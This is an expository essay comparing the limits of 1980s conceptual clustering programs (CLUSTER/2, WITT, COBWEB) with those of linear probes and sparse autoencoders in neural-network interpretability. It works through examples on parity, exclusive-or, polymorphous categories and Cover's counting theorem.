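# How a learner's description language limits the regularities it can find: conceptual clustering, linear probes and sparse feature dictionaries

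## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Conceptual clustering is a family of machine-learning methods, most of them from the 1980s, that sort objects into groups and produce a readable description of each group. The descriptions were mostly conjunctions, which list features that an object must have all at once. Such a program can miss a strong pattern in its data because its description language cannot express it. Researchers now use linear probes and sparse autoencoders to search the internal activity of neural networks for concepts that people can understand. These tools can also return only what their form allows. The question here is how much of the old limit carries over to them.

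Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, give a simple example from symbolic learning of how a description language limits what a program can learn. They worked by hand through the problem of a program that must learn when a certain method of integration applies. The method solves the integral of cos⁷x by splitting off one cosine, rewriting the remaining cos⁶x as (1 − sin²x)³ and substituting u = sin x, which leaves a polynomial. It works for every odd power because splitting off one cosine leaves an even power. Suppose the program is given examples in which the method works for the fifth and seventh powers and fails for the sixth. Its vocabulary for exponents includes particular numbers, "integer" and "real number", but not "odd integer". Any description that covers both 5 and 7 also covers 6, so the program cannot return a description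 consistent with the examples, although a person would easily see the pattern.

Adding the expression "5 or 7" to the language would fit all three examples but go wrong at 9. Utgoff and Mitchell preferred to trace back through the solution to see why it had worked. This yields the missing term, which is the condition that (c − 1)/2 is an integer, where c is the power.

### Restriction and preference

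A learner's description language is the set of groupings of inputs that the learner can state. Two programs that write their rules differently but can pick out the same groupings have the same language. In an example from Dietterich's review of the field, *Machine Learning*, a learner whose only hypotheses are single intervals of the number line cannot include 1 and 3 while leaving out 2.

Most description languages can express only a tiny fraction of the possible groups of objects. Dietterich counts 3ⁿ conjunctions over n yes-or-no features, since a conjunction can include each feature, include its negation or omit it. Ten features therefore give 59,049 conjunctions. The same features distinguish 1,024 kinds of object, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible groups of these kinds, a number with more than 300 digits.

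A restriction limits which descriptions the language can state, while a preference is a rule that favours some of those descriptions over others. Dietterich calls these "restricted hypothesis space bias" and "preference bias". Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction between representational and procedural bias, and call a representational bias correct if the language includes the concept to be learned.

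Their example concerns toy blocks, some of which stay put on a table while others roll off. Shape determines which, but the learner isn't told this. It sees a small blue cube that stays and a small red sphere that rolls. A learner that can describe shape but prefers to use size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. When a small blue sphere then rolls off the table, the learner has to use shape instead. A learner whose language has no word for shape can't do this, however many more blocks it sees.

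So data can overturn a preference, at least where some example can contradict the favoured description, but it cannot overturn a restriction. A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so no example can show that a description gives a wrong answer, and a strong enough preference can exclude a concept about as firmly as a restriction would.

### Concepts inside a neural network

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 numbers as a typical length. One can picture the vector as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number.

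What it means to find a concept in such a space depends on what a concept is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of inputs that have it, so "French" is the set of French texts. It uses this definition because people interpret the parts of a network by comparing the examples that activate them. If every French text in a collection is a recipe and every recipe is in French, we can't tell "French" from "recipe" using that collection alone. But defining concepts as sets lets us use the same definition of a description language for activation vectors as for blocks, and measure how well a human concept matches a learned one by counting inputs.

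The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how networks store concepts. It holds that each concept has a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the activation vector, w₁ to w_d are the directions of the d concepts, and f₁ to f_d are their strengths. For any one input, most of the strengths are zero. The vector for a French sentence about a dog would be roughly the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction.

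Researchers do not agree on how to state the hypothesis, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, that all concepts a network uses have such directions, from a weak one, that some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that lacks a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues would therefore test the claim one concept at a time, for a stated model, layer and data set. That seems right, and it means the hypothesis alone cannot guarantee that a linear tool will find any particular concept.

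A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Superposition means storing more concepts than that, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small trained networks do this, arranging their concepts in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, but it makes only cautious claims about what carries over to real networks.

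*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the triangle as a worked example. Three concepts share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). A simple way to read a concept back is to take the dot product of the activation vector and the concept's direction (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results), then replace a negative result with zero.

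| Concepts present | Activation vector | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at full strength | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 at full strength, 2 at half | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three at full strength | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the readout is exact, so three concepts fit into two dimensions without loss. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as for an empty input, so no method can tell the two apart. In the half-strength row, the readout misses concept 2 completely, but the vector still contains the information needed to recover it. A method that looks for two directions, and a positive amount of each, that add up to (0.75, 0.43) finds only the correct answer.

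Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish concepts that are linearly encoded from concepts that a linear operation can recover, which people often confuse. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also treats these as separate assumptions, and shows that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction that stores it.

A linear probe is the simpler of the two tools. It is a linear classifier trained to predict labels that a person has given to activation vectors, such as "French" or "not French". It gives each new vector a score, and its accuracy is the share of its predictions that are right. A probe tests one concept, which somebody must name beforehand. Shi and colleagues add that high accuracy shows only that the concept can be read from the activations, not that the network uses it.

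A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in unlabeled activation vectors. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them, so each input is represented by a short list of active entries and their strengths. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for the language model GPT-2 that has 49,152 entries. A latent is one unit of this system, with its dictionary direction and the rule for when it switches on. Latents are learned without names, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and describes what they share.

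### Four outcomes of a search

Suppose that a network does represent some concept, and that someone goes looking for it with a tool of this kind. In the best case the tool states the regularity whole: one description matches the concept's set of inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster at the edge, which a single straight line can cut off from the rest, some of them had one latent that was active on exactly the right points. It had an F1 score of 1, the maximum. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a latent's active inputs that have the concept, and recall, the share of the concept's inputs that activate the latent.)

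A learner may also find a regularity only in fragments, as several partial descriptions. For example, it may return "5 or 7" instead of "odd integer". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the same thing on a larger scale. Where a concept's activation vectors form a curved shape, the autoencoders cover it with many local, partly redundant latents, and no single latent shows the shape. One should expect fragments when an autoencoder's language has no expression for the whole. The integration program returned nothing because it needed an exact description, but an autoencoder only has to rebuild its vectors, and partial descriptions are enough for that. Fragments don't prove that the language lacks an expression for the whole, however, because training can also favor them when the language has one.

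In other cases the learner's language can express the concept, but training does not select it. The cluster at the edge is also an example of this. In an autoencoder with an average of nine latents active per input, the best single latent scored only 0.475 on that cluster, although one well-placed latent is enough to identify it. Three latents in combination reached 0.996. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more severe failure on synthetic data with known concepts. Three of the four designs tested accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, even with settings matched to the data, so reconstruction quality alone would not have revealed the failure.

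Finally, people may give the wrong name to a regularity that a tool has found. Zhang and colleagues looked for latents that respond to a word's first letter in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The latent that best covered words beginning with "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so the pattern it detected was closer to "a b near the start". A rule written for it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, so the usual check on held-out tokens would have passed a clearly inaccurate description.

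### Reading "no feature found"

Failing to find a concept in a feature dictionary does not show that the model lacks it. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, could list every London borough when asked, but Anthropic's researchers could find latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million. For a concept such as deception, the model's own answers are not much use as a check, so it is much easier to conclude wrongly that the model lacks the concept.

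Probes can mislead in the same way. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two concepts share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. A linear readout accounts for at most half the variation in either concept. A readout that can also set negative values to zero accounts for about 99% of it when each concept appears in one input in a hundred. A probe can also fail because the researcher tests for the wrong concepts. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a network trained on Othello move sequences. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt might well have reported that the network had no linear representation of the board.

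*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists further innocent explanations for a missing latent: the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data set. The remedy depends on the explanation. If the language cannot express the concept, more training data will not help and the form of the tool has to change. If the language can express the concept but training did not find it, a different objective might recover it. If the dictionary already contains the concept but its latent is badly described, the dictionary can stay as it is.

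A failed search is some evidence that a concept is absent when the searcher has shown that the tool could have found it, for instance by planting a similar concept and recovering it. Utgoff and Mitchell had an advantage over most people who use these tools today because their examples were labelled. If the labels were correct and no description was consistent with all the examples, their language had to be at fault. Researchers who train an autoencoder on unlabelled activations can't prove this in the same way, because they have no labels to check the descriptions against.

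## How the concept language limits conceptual clustering

Most clustering methods need only a function f(A, B), supplied by the analyst, that measures how alike the descriptions of two objects are. The program then groups objects that score high together. Some methods also take the surrounding objects, E, into account, so the measure becomes f(A, B, E). Fisher and Langley (1985), in *Methods of Conceptual Clustering and their Relation to Numerical Taxonomy*, give the example of the numbers 1 and 9, which count as more alike in a collection running from 1 to 100 than in one from 1 to 10. With either measure, the program may return groups that nobody can describe.

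Ryszard Michalski, who defined conceptual clustering in 1980, and his colleague Robert Stepp added a fourth term, C, the set of concepts available for describing the objects. They called the resulting measure, f(A, B, E, C), conceptual cohesiveness. Two objects belong together to the extent that C offers a good description of a group containing both. Michalski and Stepp illustrated this with points that form two nearly touching circles. Where the circles come closest, a point on one has its nearest neighbour on the other. A program that clusters by distance puts these two points in the same cluster, although a person sees two circles and separates them.

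The person can do this only because "circle" is among the person's concepts. Fisher and Langley work through a similar case in which each concept is a ring, meaning all the points whose distance from some centre lies between two limits. They conclude that restricting the concepts a program can use also restricts the clusterings it can build. In a footnote, they add that no existing conceptual clustering program could handle a concept as complex as a ring. So these programs could not find the groupings in pictures of this kind, which were used to argue for the new method.

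### How a conjunctive clusterer works

Michalski's first program was CLUSTER/PAF, and he and Stepp followed it with CLUSTER/2. Both describe a group by a "complex", a conjunction of conditions on the attributes. Each condition lists one or more permitted values, as in "body covering is hair or feathers, and the heart has four chambers". If an attribute may take any value, the complex leaves it out. For yes-or-no attributes, a complex is an ordinary conjunction.

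The user chooses the number of clusters, K. The program picks K objects at random as seeds and builds a "star" for each one, which is the set of the most general complexes that cover that seed and none of the other seeds. Taking one complex from each star gives a candidate clustering. These complexes usually overlap, so the program sets aside the objects that fall under more than one, narrows each complex to fit the objects that remain, and then adds the others back one by one, each to the complex that gives the best score. The aim is a disjoint cover, in which every object falls under exactly one complex and no possible object could fall under two.

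There are usually several such covers, and the program chooses among them using criteria that the user ranks by importance. One criterion is sparseness, the number of possible objects that a complex covers but that do not occur in the data. A complex with low sparseness fits its objects tightly. Other criteria favor descriptions that mention few attributes, or clusters whose descriptions differ on many attributes. The program then starts again with new seeds from the best clustering, taken from the middle of each cluster while the results are improving and from the edges when they are not.

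Fisher and Langley ran one round of this by hand on a mammal, a bird, a reptile and two amphibians, described by body covering, heart chambers, body temperature and fertilisation. They took the mammal and the reptile as seeds. The seeds differ on three attributes, so each seed's star has three complexes and there are nine ways to pair them. In one pair, the mammal's complex is "four or three heart chambers" and the reptile's is "imperfect four or three". Both amphibians have three chambers and fall under both complexes, so the program sets them aside and later puts them with the reptile. All nine pairs end with the mammal and bird in one cluster and the other three animals in the second.

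The final description of the first cluster covers two possible kinds of animal, and both occur in the data, so its sparseness is 0. The description of the second covers eight possible kinds, of which three occur, so its sparseness is 5.

Fisher and Langley had ranked difference between clusters as the most important criterion. If they had put simplicity first, the program would have placed the first amphibian with the mammal and bird, because the description of that cluster would then not need to include body temperature. The ranking is a preference that the user can change, but the concept language also imposes a less visible restriction that applies under any ranking. The four attributes have 4, 3, 2 and 2 values, so there are 48 possible kinds of animal and 945 possible complexes. The 48 kinds can form about 280 trillion different groups, and almost none of these can appear as a cluster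 with its own description.

### A strong pattern that short conjunctions miss

Tom Mitchell made the same kind of count in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). With five yes-or-no features, the 243 conjunctions can describe only about one in 18 million of the 2³² possible groups of objects. Linear classifiers can describe more, but still a small share. Most of the missing groups are jumbles that nobody would want to find, but the limit matters if some of them are strong patterns in real data.

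Here is a small example of a strong pattern that is missing. Suppose that objects have three yes-or-no attributes, x, y and z, written as a string of 1s and 0s. The objects with an even number of 1s are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and each makes up 20% of the data. The four with an odd number of 1s make up 5% each. If somebody tells us x and y, we can guess z and be right 80% of the time. But a program that looks only at short conjunctions sees nothing unusual:

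| Description | Share of the data | Share if the attributes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute, such as x = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Two attributes, such as x = 1 and y = 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Three attributes, even (such as 110) | 20% | 12.5% |
| Three attributes, odd (such as 111) | 5% | 12.5% |
| "An even number of 1s" | 80% | 50% |

Information theory gives a measure of the pattern's strength. Three independent attributes, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, carry 3 bits of information per object. The three attributes here carry 2.72 bits, because each is partly predictable from the other two. The difference of about 0.28 bits is the total dependence among the attributes, and none of it can be detected by examining them singly or in pairs.

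A conjunctive clusterer does no better if the odd objects never occur. The only conjunction that covers 000, 011, 101 and 110 is the one with no conditions, which also covers the four odd objects and so has a sparseness of 4. If the user asks for two clusters, the program can split the objects on x, but each half still covers two objects that never occur, so the total sparseness is still 4. With four clusters, each object gets its own complex and sparseness falls to zero. The four complexes together cover exactly the right objects, but none of them includes the property the objects share, which is an even number of 1s.

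Any group of objects with yes-or-no attributes is a union of conjunctions, if only because one can list its members one at a time. A conjunctive learner can return these fragments, rather than lose the group, if the user allows enough clusters, its preference for simplicity does not rule out long descriptions, and each fragment is common enough to notice. The last condition soon fails as attributes are added. With ten attributes and the same 80–20 split, there are 512 even kinds of object. In a sample of 1,000, each would appear between one and two times on average, so hardly any would stand out from the odd kinds. A conjunctive learner would therefore lose the group, even though the regularity is as strong as before, with about 800 even objects in the sample compared with the 500 expected by chance.

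Sometimes the language can express a grouping but the search does not find it. RUMMAGE, another program that Fisher and Langley describe, builds a tree by splitting the data on one attribute at a time, and chooses each split by how well the resulting clusters can be described. A path through the tree is a conjunction, so RUMMAGE can express conjunctions. But it generally misses clusterings that only a conjunction of values implies, because no single split leading to them looks good. Fisher and Langley suggest looking several splits ahead, which would probably solve much of the problem but take more computation. In the example with x, y and z, looking two splits ahead would be enough to show that z has become predictable.

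### Categories with no defining feature

Parity (whether a count is even or odd) is an unusual pattern. A more common problem is a category whose members share most of a set of features, with no single feature that all of them have. Psychologists call such categories polymorphous. They are usually defined by an "m of n" rule, such as at least two of the features a, b and c. A conjunctive language has to state this rule as "a and b, or a and c, or b and c". Larger rules need more conjunctions, and "at least five of ten" needs 252.

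Hanson argues in *Machine Learning, Clustering and Polymorphy* (2013, first published in 1986) that most human categories are of this kind, so conjunctive programs produce classes that people find unnatural. Hanson tested this with ten drawings of toy trains that one of Michalski's programs had divided into two classes. Five trains had a short car and a closed top. The program described the other five as having either two cars or a car with a jagged top, which splits one class into two fragments. Thirteen people each sorted the trains into two piles in five different ways, and nobody produced the program's classes. When the same people saw the trains with their class labels and tried to guess the rule, only one, a computer scientist, came close. The others settled on rules that allowed polymorphy.

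The study used one set of trains and 13 people, five of them from a mathematics or computer science research group. It is decent evidence that a readable description is not enough to make a class seem natural to people, though Michalski had offered such naturalness as an advantage of his approach. It is weaker evidence on whether the program missed a pattern in the trains, since there is no independently correct way to divide ten trains.

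Hanson's program, WITT, looks for polymorphous categories directly. It uses dense regions of the data as seeds for categories, then adds objects to each category as long as the category stays cohesive and distinct from the others. When it can add no more, it looks for new seeds, and if it finds none, it tries merging categories. It stops when none of these steps helps, and may leave some objects unclustered. The user sets how much polymorphy to allow. WITT can find categories with no defining feature because it measures cohesion by the correlations between pairs of features. If a, b and c tend to occur together, each pair is correlated even though many members lack one of the three.

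In a second test, five psychologists sorted seven abstracts from their field, and WITT received 12 yes-or-no features for each abstract. Its categories exactly matched those of two psychologists. This is limited evidence, because there were only seven abstracts and someone had to find the intermediate parameter setting that produced the match. Talmon (1993) showed in *An Analysis of the WITT Algorithm* that the program's original measures had serious shortcomings, and proposed others that make its thresholds depend less on the particular data.

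A program that scores categories by pairwise correlation has no reason to group the even objects together, because x, y and z are pairwise independent among them. It could find part of the parity pattern by splitting the data on x, since y and z agree in 80% of the objects with x = 0 and differ in 80% of those with x = 1. But it would then have a separate rule for each half of the data, and each half contains both even and odd objects.

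### COBWEB and category utility

COBWEB, the best-known conceptual clustering program, describes classes with probabilities instead of conjunctions. *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering* (Fisher, 1987) explains how COBWEB builds a tree of classes from objects that arrive one at a time. For each class, the program stores the number of members and, for every attribute, how many members have each value. It uses these counts to calculate the probability of each value within the class, and describes the class by the list of these probabilities.

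A new object enters at the top of the tree and moves down. At each level COBWEB considers adding it to one of the existing classes or giving it a class of its own. It also considers merging the two classes that suit the object best, or splitting the best one into its subclasses. It chooses whichever option gives the highest category utility, a score that the psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter had devised to predict which categories people find most basic. ("Bird" is more basic than "animal" or "robin", for example, and people recognise things as birds faster.)

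Category utility measures how much easier it is to guess an object's attributes if one knows its class. Suppose that a guesser names each value as often as it occurs. If 90% of a class can fly, the guesser says "flies" 90% of the time and is right on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of guesses. The expected number of correct guesses for a member of the class is therefore the sum of the squared probabilities over all attributes and values. Gennari, Langley and Fisher (1989), in *Models of Incremental Concept Formation*, give the complete formula for K classes, which amounts to:

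CU = (1/K) × [ Σₖ P(Cₖ) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)² ]

Here Cₖ is a class, Aᵢ an attribute and Vᵢⱼ one of its values. The first sum is the expected number of correct guesses when the class is known, and the second is the expected number when it isn't. Dividing by K makes clusterings with different numbers of classes comparable. Without this, the program could always raise its score by making more classes. A value that is equally common in every class adds nothing to the score.

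This works well for polymorphous categories. Suppose that 111 and 000 each make up 35% of the data and the other six kinds of object make up 5% each. If the objects are divided by whether they have at least two 1s, each attribute takes its usual value 90% of the time within each class, and the category utility is 0.48. Dividing them on any single attribute gives 0.43. So COBWEB's score is higher for the "two of three" grouping, which cannot be expressed as a single conjunction.

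Fisher's experiments show the same strength on real data. Given the votes of US senators on 14 key issues in 1985, COBWEB divided the senators into groups that corresponded roughly to liberals and conservatives, although no vote was unanimous within either group. Fisher notes that one could describe the conservatives by a rule such as casting two out of three particular votes. COBWEB can also find classes with defining features. Given 47 cases of soybean disease without their diagnoses, it recovered all four diseases. One of them, charcoal rot, had five attribute values that appeared in all of its cases and in no others. Conjunctive classes are thus a special case of probabilistic ones, in which some of the probabilities are 0 or 1.

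Dividing the parity data into even and odd objects gives a category utility of zero. Half the objects in each class have x = 1, as do half of all objects, and the same is true of y and z. A guesser who knows an object's class therefore expects 1.5 correct guesses out of three, the same as one who doesn't. Dividing the objects on x scores 0.25, although that division reveals only the value of x.

The highest score on these data is 0.295, for clusterings with four classes that each contain one even object and one odd neighbour. One of them is {000, 001}, {010, 011}, {100, 101} and {110, 111}. In each of these classes, x and y are fixed and z takes its more common value 80% of the time, so the clustering captures the dependence among the attributes. COBWEB's step-by-step search may not find such a clustering, but if it does, COBWEB will make good predictions without a class for "even".

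COBWEB can put any set of objects in a class, but its descriptions cannot always tell two classes apart. It describes the even class by giving x, y and z each a probability of 0.5, and it describes the odd class in exactly the same way. If someone built the two classes by hand and presented a new object, the program could not place it, because 000 and 001 would fit either class equally well. People often remark that COBWEB's language is a language only in a loose sense, because a fully probabilistic description can describe any concept. This is partly true, since COBWEB keeps every object it has seen as a separate node at the bottom of the tree, as Gennari and colleagues point out, and any group of objects is therefore a collection of these nodes, although a list of members is not much of a description.

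So the remark is wrong if a description has to separate members from non-members. COBWEB's language is also limited, though differently from conjunctions. It records how common each value is within a class, but not which values occur together. Dividing a class into smaller ones, as the four-class clustering does, recovers some of this information, but the parent class's description remains uninformative.

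Fisher's own results contain a hint of this. He tested how well COBWEB could predict missing values in the soybean cases. After seeing half of the cases, it averaged 87% accuracy across all attributes, compared with 74% for always guessing the most common value. COBWEB predicted the diagnosis correctly 100% of the time, against 36% for the simpler method, but it did worse than the simpler method on four attributes. Across the 36 attributes, its advantage had a correlation of 0.88 with how well each attribute could be predicted from the others, taken one at a time. That is an impressive result for data whose regularities show up in pairs. But an attribute that depended only on the parity of two others would score zero on Fisher's measure of dependence, and the experiment doesn't show how COBWEB would do on it. Fisher expected real domains to have plenty of dependence between attributes, which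 seems right and may be why the limit attracted little notice.

### Why not allow every description?

Extending the language to express every group of objects would leave the learner unable to generalise unless something else guided it, as Mitchell's 1980 paper proves. Suppose that the learner keeps every group consistent with the labelled examples it has seen. For each consistent group that includes an unseen object, the language can also express the same group without that object. This second group is consistent too, because none of the examples concerned that object. Exactly half of the consistent groups therefore include the object, and this is true of every unseen object, however many examples the learner has had.

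Three yes-or-no attributes distinguish eight objects, which can form 256 different groups. Labels for seven of the objects rule out all but two of these groups, one that includes the eighth object and one that doesn't. The learner has therefore only memorised the seven labels and has no basis for predicting the eighth.

A conjunctive learner can conclude much more from far fewer examples. Suppose it learns that 110 and 111 belong to a concept and 000 does not. Three conjunctions fit these examples: "x = 1", "y = 1" and "x = 1 and y = 1". All three exclude 001, so the learner can conclude that this unseen object does not belong. This conclusion depends entirely on the restriction to conjunctions. If the true concept were "an even number of 1s, or 111", the only difference in the examples would be that 000 belongs, and a conjunctive learner could be just as confident but wrong.

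Mitchell's argument shows only that something besides the examples has to favour some groups over others. A restricted language can do this, but so can a preference for some descriptions over others. Utgoff and Mitchell mention that in Michalski's programs for learning from examples, a human user wrote rules for which descriptions to prefer. A learner could in principle use a language that can describe every group, and try the simplest descriptions first. But any measure of simplicity depends on which terms are basic. "An even number of 1s" is a short description for a learner that can count and a long one for a learner that can only list conjunctions. Removing the restriction therefore leaves much of the original problem, because the choice of basic terms still affects which descriptions the learner reaches first.

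### Adding terms when the language fails

Utgoff and Mitchell proposed keeping the language small and extending it only when no description in it fits all the labelled examples. The program then has to decide what term to add and fit it into the existing language.

They distinguish two sources of new terms. A syntactic source combines existing terms using "and", "or" and "not". For integrating powers of cosine, one such source produces "5 or 7" and another produces "any integer except 6". Both terms fit the examples, but they classify almost every other power differently. An analytic source found "odd integer", a term that combining existing terms is unlikely to produce. It works backward from the last line of the solution, a sum of terms that the program can integrate, and determines what must have been true at each earlier step for the next step to work.

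When several sources propose new terms, the program has to choose among them. It can choose "odd integer" over "5 or 7" because the analysis has shown that an odd power is sufficient for the method to work, and because "odd integer" is more general. Without the analysis, the program would have had to compare the proposals on weaker grounds, such as how often each source had been right. Utgoff and Mitchell also suggest that the program could construct an example that the proposals classify differently and get its label from the trainer. An example with an eighth power would distinguish the two syntactic proposals.

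The program can add "5 or 7" for use in this one problem, or make it a general term to consider whenever exponents come up, which changes the bias much more. It also has to place each new term in a hierarchy of existing terms, ordered from general to specific. This is easy for "trigonometric function other than tangent", which goes just below "trigonometric function". It is harder for "odd integer", because the analysis defines it only as a real number c for which (c − 1)/2 is an integer. The program needs some arithmetic to infer that every such c is itself an integer. Misplacing the term may do little harm, since "odd integer" and "integer" still pick out the right numbers if the program puts them side by side instead of putting "odd integer" below "integer".

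Many proposed terms will be wrong, and each one that stays in the language gives the learner more descriptions to consider, so Utgoff and Mitchell wanted a way to add terms tentatively and withdraw them later. They also found analysis generally too difficult to rely on alone, even in symbolic integration, where the program has an explicit record of every step and a definition of success. Conceptual clustering has neither. When COBWEB divides the parity data on x, the division gets a positive score and no example contradicts it, so nothing prompts a search for a better term.

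## What a linear probe can express

A linear probe learns from labels, which COBWEB lacked, so a bad fit shows up as errors. But the probe can still return only a description that its language contains. For an activation vector x, it answers "yes" if

w · x + b > 0

where w is a list of weights, one for each dimension, and b is a single number, the offset. The points where the left side equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The points on the "yes" side form a half-space. The probe's description language consists of the half-spaces of activation space and nothing else.

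Researchers usually choose the weights by logistic regression, which turns the score s = w · x + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, often with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method sets w to the average vector of the inputs that have the concept minus the average of those that lack it, and places the boundary halfway between the two averages. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares both kinds of probe for truth in medical question answering, because the simpler kind has no learned weights.

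The difference of averages and logistic regression have the same language but can choose different half-spaces. Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to a text's activation vector, "happy" adds (1.2, 1.6), and each concept occurs independently in half of the texts. The difference of averages for "cat" is (1, 0), with the boundary at a score of 1.1. A text with only "cat" scores 1 and a text with only "happy" scores 1.2, so the probe gets both wrong. With the weights (1, −0.75), "cat" adds 1 to the score and "happy" adds 0, so a boundary between 0 and 1 classifies all four combinations of the concepts correctly. Logistic regression can find such a boundary, but the difference of averages does not because of how it sets its weights, even though its language includes one.

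### Conjunctions and "m of n" rules

Suppose that a network stores concepts as the linear representation hypothesis describes, and that their directions are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For each concept there is then a list of weights that reads its strength and ignores every other concept, as (1, −0.75) does for "cat". By adding such lists together, a probe can compute any weighted sum of the strengths. If p, q and r are 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, this is enough to state many familiar rules:

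| Rule | Probe |
|---|---|
| p and q | p + q − 1.5 > 0 |
| p or q | p + q − 0.5 > 0 |
| p but not q | p − q − 0.5 > 0 |
| p, together with q or r | 2p + q + r − 2.5 > 0 |
| At least two of p, q and r | p + q + r − 1.5 > 0 |
| At least five of ten concepts | sum of all ten − 4.5 > 0 |

Every conjunction of yes-or-no concepts is a half-space, so a linear probe can express everything that a conjunctive learner can express about those concepts. It can also express polymorphous categories. For example, a single probe can represent "at least five of ten", which would otherwise take 252 conjunctions.

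### Why exclusive-or is missing

"Exactly one of p and q", or exclusive-or, is not a half-space. Suppose that some probe stated it, with weight u on p, weight v on q and offset b. Then four conditions would hold:

- neither present: b ≤ 0
- only p present: u + b > 0
- only q present: v + b > 0
- both present: u + v + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives u + v + 2b > 0, which contradicts the sum of the other two, u + v + 2b ≤ 0.

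The proof assumes only that the activation vector for "both" plus the vector for "neither" equals the sum of the vectors for "only p" and "only q". This is true whenever each concept adds its own direction to the vector, however many dimensions the vector has, so extra dimensions do not help.

*Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) gives a more general test. A rule on yes-or-no features is a half-space unless some collection of cases that satisfy the rule has the same sum as an equally large collection of cases that do not (a case may appear more than once). For example, a French recipe and a German poem satisfy the concept "French recipe or German poem", while a French poem and a German recipe do not. Both pairs contain the same four features in total, so no linear probe can express this concept, although a person would have no trouble with it. The parity example of the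 previous section fails the same test.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied limits of this kind in 1969. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists Minsky and Papert's results among the causes of a temporary decline in neural-network research.

One can count exactly how much the language leaves out when there are only a few features:

| Yes-or-no features | Possible groups | Half-spaces | Conjunctions |
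|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 27 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 81 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 243 |

With two binary features, a linear classifier can express every group except exclusive-or and its opposite. With five, it can express 389 times as many groups as a conjunctive learner, but still only about one in 45,000 of all possible groups. Linear probes therefore have the same kind of limit as the old conceptual clusterers, although the set of descriptions they can express is much larger and differently shaped.

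### Fitting any labels at all

These counts seem to conflict with a common experience, which is that a linear probe can fit almost any labels in its training data. The explanation lies in a counting theorem that several people proved independently and that now usually carries Thomas Cover's name. It concerns n points in general position, which means roughly that no more of them lie on any one flat surface than must do so. If the classifier has D adjustable weights, counting the offset as one, the number of ways it can divide the points into "yes" and "no" is

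C(n, D) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose D−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one new point to n old ones. Any division of the old points that the classifier can make extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some boundary that makes the division passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so C(n, D−1) divisions extend in two ways. Therefore C(n+1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

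For four points in a plane and three weights, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 divisions, which matches the table. For the eight corners of a cube it gives 128, but the true number is 104. The formula overcounts because each face contains four corners, so the corners are not in general position.

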